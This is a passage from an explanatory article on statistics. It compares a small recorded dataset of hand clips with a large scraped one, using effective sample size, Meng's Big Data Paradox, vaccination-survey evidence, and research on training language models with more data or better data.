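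Deliberate tampering is worse still. Diochnos describes a 1993 result by Kearns and Li that if an adversary can replace both the examples and the labels in about 4.8% of the data, no method can guarantee an error rate below 5%, however large the dataset is. The scraped set is more exposed to tampering than the recorded set, because anyone can upload a video.

### The cost of repeated people

In the recorded set, the 50 clips of each volunteer resemble each other because they show the same hand, habits and sleeve. The correlation r between two clips of the same person measures this resemblance. r is 0 if the two clips are no more alike than clips of different people, and 1 if the second clip adds nothing to the first.

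With m clips per person, each clip varies on its own and also moves together with m − 1 others. The variance of an average is therefore larger than for independent clips by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

which survey statisticians call the design effect. For 50 clips and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The recorded set's 2,000 clips are then worth 2,000 / 5.9, or about 340.

Taking more clips from the same recordings barely helps. With 250 clips per person, the set's 10,000 clips would be worth 386 independent ones, and no number of clips from these 40 people could be worth more than 40 / 0.1 = 400. Adding ten volunteers to the original 40, with 50 clips each, would raise the worth to 424. If the team had recorded 400 people and kept five clips of each, the same total of 2,000 clips would be worth about 1,430.

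The calculation is for an average, such as the share of clips that show a grip, and it assumes that each person's clips are alike to the same degree. It is only a rough guide to how well a trained program will work on people who aren't in the dataset. The correlation also depends on what the user measures. Two clips of one person may have almost unrelated labels but nearly identical skin and lighting.

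The recorded set's team can calculate the correlation because each clip carries a volunteer's code. For the scraped set, the reduction in effective size depends on how many videos the clips came from. If 20,000 videos supplied five clips each, and clips from one video had a correlation of 0.1, the set would be worth about 71,000 independent clips. If 100 videos supplied 1,000 clips each, with the same correlation, it would be worth about 990.

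### The cost of biased selection

Meng's formula is for data collected without random sampling. Suppose a user wants to know what share of the 10 million clips on the web show a grip, but has only the 100,000 in the scraped set. For each of the 10 million clips, G is 1 if the clip shows a grip and 0 if it doesn't, and R is 1 if the collector took the clip and 0 if not. The share that the collector took is f, here 1%.

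The average of G within the dataset is the average of R × G over all 10 million clips, divided by f. The error is the difference between this and the true average of G:

error = (average of R × G − f × average of G) / f

The part in brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation multiplied by the spread (standard deviation) of each. Because R is only ever 0 or 1, its spread is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives Meng's identity:

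error = correlation × √((1 − f) / f) × spread of G

This formula is exact, however the collector chose the clips. It includes the quality of the selection, the share of the population covered, and how much the clips vary, but not the absolute number of clips.

Suppose the correlation is 0.005 and half of all clips show a grip, so the spread is 0.5. The error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of k clips has a typical error of 0.5 / √k, which is also 2.5 points when k is about 400. For this purpose, the 100,000 clips are worth about 400 random ones. The usual formula for the margin of error would give about 0.3 points, so a user would be confident in a wrong answer. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

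A correlation of 0.005 can come from a small bias, such as the collector taking 1.05% of the clips that show a grip and 0.95% of those that don't. A random choice from 10 million clips would typically give a correlation of about 0.0003. If the web held 100 million clips and the correlation stayed at 0.005, the same 100,000 clips would be worth only about 40 randomly chosen ones.

Meng estimated a correlation of this size from a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election. Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their choice in it. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's share no more accurately than answers from 400 randomly chosen voters, all of whom responded. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports the same pattern in 2024, with errors for Trump that exceeded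 ten standard deviations in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas, but stayed within the expected range in small states such as Vermont.

Nobody can calculate the correlation from the dataset alone, because R is 1 for everything in it. Meng could calculate it only after the votes had been counted. The identity also assumes that the recorded values are true, and it applies only to averages.

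### A test on vaccination surveys

In early 2021, three surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was also counting the doses, which gave Bradley and colleagues a rare chance to check surveys against official figures.

| Survey | Typical number of answers | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
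| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its margin of error included the CDC's count in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10 in April. Even if the CDC's count was off by 10%, that could not explain the larger surveys' errors of 14 and 17 points.

Part of the explanation is who answered. People with no education beyond high school made up 39% of American adults but only 21% of the Facebook sample, even after its designers had weighted the answers by age and gender, though not by education. The Axios-Ipsos survey recruited people by post and lent tablets to those without internet access.

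*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a similar result in India, where a survey with about 25,000 answers a week overestimated vaccination by 37% on average, and one with about 2,700 by 14%.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, objected in *Big data, big problems*. They accept that it overestimated vaccination, but they had designed it to detect local changes in symptoms quickly. A bias that stays constant from week to week doesn't hide a sudden rise, and tracking each large county separately takes a great many responses.

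They also tested using the survey to rank the states by vaccination rate. They simulated random samples of various sizes to find the size that would rank the states as accurately as their survey had. That size was over 70,000 people early in 2021, nearly 4,000 in late March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. The effective sample size for the national average is the wrong figure for this purpose, because a random sample of 10 or 20 people can't rank 50 states.

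Reinhart and Tibshirani were defending their own survey, but their argument is sound, and Meng had already made the same point about purpose. Even so, their figures show that 250,000 answers were only as useful as 4,000 to 70,000.

### Which set wins depends on missing facts

The three losses don't multiply, because random label errors also blur the resemblance between clips of the same person. The squared errors add up instead. If about half of the clips show a grip, and the user knows the rate of label errors and corrects the average for it, then

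1 / worth = 1 / (n(1 − 2e)²) + (m − 1)r / n + (selection correlation)² × (1 − f) / f

For the recorded set, with 5% label errors and a correlation of 0.1 between clips of one person, the first two terms give a worth of about 330. The scraped set could be worth almost anything:

| What a datasheet might have revealed about the scraped set | Worth in clips |
|---|---|
| 10% of labels wrong, 20,000 videos with five clips each, unbiased selection | 51,000 |
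| The same, but 40% of labels wrong | 3,900 |
| 10% of labels wrong, 100 videos with 1,000 clips each, unbiased selection | 990 |
| 10% of labels wrong, 20,000 videos, selection correlation 0.005 | 400 |
| The same, but selection correlation 0.01 | 100 |

The scraped set is worth less than the recorded set once the selection correlation exceeds about 0.0055. But this comparison favours the recorded set, because it ignores the bias from recruiting through one university notice. If the averages from both sets were 5 points off, the recorded set would be worth about 77 clips and the scraped set about 100, even though the scraped set is fifty times larger.

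A user can estimate the label error rate by relabelling a sample. To count the source videos, the user needs saved web addresses or has to search for matching backgrounds. Only the collector can explain how the data was selected.

Even a good datasheet wouldn't contain the selection correlation, but it might record that the collector searched for "cooking" and "DIY". A user could then expect grips to be overrepresented and look for an independent figure to compare with. Documentation can be worth more than additional clips, because the user can learn from it whether more clips would help.

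### Training on more data or on better data

Users of both sets mainly want to train a program, and a program can learn from data even when an average taken from it would be misleading. The evidence here comes mostly from language models, so it applies only loosely to clips of hands.

Early research favored larger datasets. Researchers at OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022 found scaling laws, which describe how language models' predictions improve steadily and predictably as the models, their training text and the computing power grow. In 2023, researchers at Meta presented LIMA, a large model already trained on a vast amount of text that became a capable assistant after further training on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. LIMO and s1 later did something similar for mathematics.

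This further training is called fine-tuning, and several recent experiments have varied only the data used for it. A 2025 NeurIPS competition fixed the model, the settings and the length of training, and entrants supplied the examples. In *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols*, Shin, Buriek and colleagues (2026) used the same rules to compare sets of questions about images. They measured each question's difficulty by having the model attempt it 16 times before fine-tuning.

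| Examples for fine-tuning | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.384 |
| 1,000 easy ones (15 or 16 correct attempts) | 0.440 |
| 1,000 very hard ones (at most 3 correct) | 0.472 |
| 1,000 at random | 0.475 |
| 1,000 fairly hard ones (at most 8 correct) | 0.491 |
| 5,000 at random | 0.472 |
| 10,000 at random | 0.467 |

Ten times as many random examples brought no gain, while choosing examples by difficulty added 0.016, a small improvement but larger than the variation between repeated runs. The length of training was fixed, so a larger set also meant fewer passes over each example. Shin and colleagues therefore don't claim that size is unimportant when people can adjust the training to suit it.

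Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a model on worked solutions to mathematics problems, with five passes over every set, and tested it on a competition for school students. About 500 to 1,000 randomly chosen solutions were enough to raise accuracy on the medium problems from about 10% to 90%. On the hard problems, the model scored 33.6% after training on 1,000 carefully chosen solutions and 28.4% after training on 1,000 random ones, but doubling the number of examples helped more than careful choice did. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the set until it levelled off at about 65%. The test has only 30 problems, and only some of them are hard, so differences of a few points are uncertain, and the steady rise across many sizes is stronger evidence.

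Other results are also mixed. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), three small models scored 1.82, 3.40 and 3.72 points higher when fine-tuned on selected subsets than on the full collection. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) compared sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples. The larger sets generally did better, but some smaller sets with more varied answers beat larger ones.

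*STORM-BORN* (2025) describes a set of mathematical derivations that its makers cut from 2,000 to the best 100. A small model trained on those 100 solved 8.80% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 7.96% before training and 8.11% after training on a larger selection. The test had about 1,300 problems, so each gap amounts to roughly ten problems and could be due to chance. Training on the full uncurated set lowered the score to 5.16%, a drop that is less likely to be due to chance.

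Removing examples with doubtful labels can make results worse. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) tested software that finds and deletes examples with probable label errors. This always worked better than deleting the same number of examples at random. But on one dataset, the filtered data gave worse results than the full data because losing the examples did more harm than the errors had.

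### Filtering web text

Before fine-tuning, a language model learns from trillions of words of web text, and developers normally discard most of what they collect. In *FLUX* (2026), researchers built a filter for this text in stages. Models trained on text selected only by web address and language performed worse throughout training than models trained on two established datasets. Better filters closed the gap, and the final version produced better models than either dataset while discarding less text than the earlier filters.

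In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied how filtering affects results when computing power is not a constraint. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl's archive and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They trained models of many sizes on each version until the results stopped improving or they ran out of computing power.

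The smallest model, with 15 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), continued to do worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions. Models with 330 million or more parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. Even documents with their words in random order helped large models after enough training, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

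This is good evidence that a large enough model can learn from poor text. But Mohri and colleagues estimate that, on the whole archive, training on unfiltered text would beat training on text selected by one standard filter only with about 10³⁰ calculations, some 2,000 times as many as they estimate for the largest recent training runs. The 10³⁰ figure is extrapolated from much smaller experiments. They expect filtering to remain important while computing power is limited.

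They also distinguish useless text from false text. Random strings did little lasting harm, but they expect that a model would learn "The capital of France is Copenhagen" if it read the sentence often enough. In a small check of the archive, documents that supported the correct answer to a test question outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least ten to one. In the scraped set, a blurred clip is useless like a random string, but a resting hand labelled "gripping" is false like the sentence about Copenhagen.

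*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) offers a theory that fits this pattern. In its mathematical model, a well-chosen subset can beat the full data when labels are poor or computing power is short, and otherwise more data is better.

### When more data wins

Random noise averages out. In an experiment in *Linear Distance Metric Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), 45% of the labels were wrong, yet accuracy approached 100% as the training set grew to 200,000 examples. The researchers had matched their method to the type of noise, which people working with real data can seldom do.

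Small sets also miss rare cases, and careful labelling cannot fix this. If one clip in 1,000 shows someone holding a needle, the recorded set will contain about two such clips and has a 14% chance of containing none. The scraped set will contain about 100. The problem is worse for people than for clips. If one person in 50 has a condition that changes their grip, there is a 45% chance that none of the 40 volunteers has it.

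A program may fail on cases missing from its training data, and a small test set won't reveal the failure. Effective sample size doesn't capture this problem because it measures how well a dataset estimates an average. A dataset with an effective sample size of 330 clips for estimating the share of grips may be useless for training or testing a program on left-handed people with arthritis.

A user can sometimes use both datasets. Meng advises people who combine sources to give small, high-quality ones far more weight than their size alone would justify. Someone could train a program on the scraped set and use the recorded set to measure how often the program is wrong, at least for young adults in a laboratory.

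### How to compare two datasets

1. Name the use, including the people and situations it involves. For a study of how the wrist moves before a grip, the scraped set is worth nothing, because it has no sensor readings. For finding hands in home videos, it covers far more of what matters.

2. Rule out any dataset that an audit disqualifies for that use, as the missing licence disqualifies the scraped set.

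3. Estimate each loss as a range. Relabel a random sample to find the error rate, and check whether the errors follow a pattern. Count the people or sources, not just the clips. Read how the collector selected the data, and look for an outside figure to check against.

4. Compare the datasets at both ends of the ranges. If one wins throughout, choose it. If the order changes, find out more about the quantity that changes it before collecting anything new.

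Suppose the scraped set has a licence, and a university team wants a program that finds grips in home videos. The team relabels 200 clips and finds 40 errors, so the true error rate is probably between 15% and 26%. Even with those errors, the set is worth as much as 23,000 to 49,000 correctly labelled clips. If the clips come from too few source videos, that could fall to a few hundred, so the team should next find out how many source videos there are.

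The formulas are for averages, so the last comparison should be an experiment. The team trains the same program separately on each set, with enough passes for each version to reach its best result, and tests both versions on home videos from neither set. A few hundred test clips, each from a different household and carefully labeled twice, would be enough to reveal a large difference.
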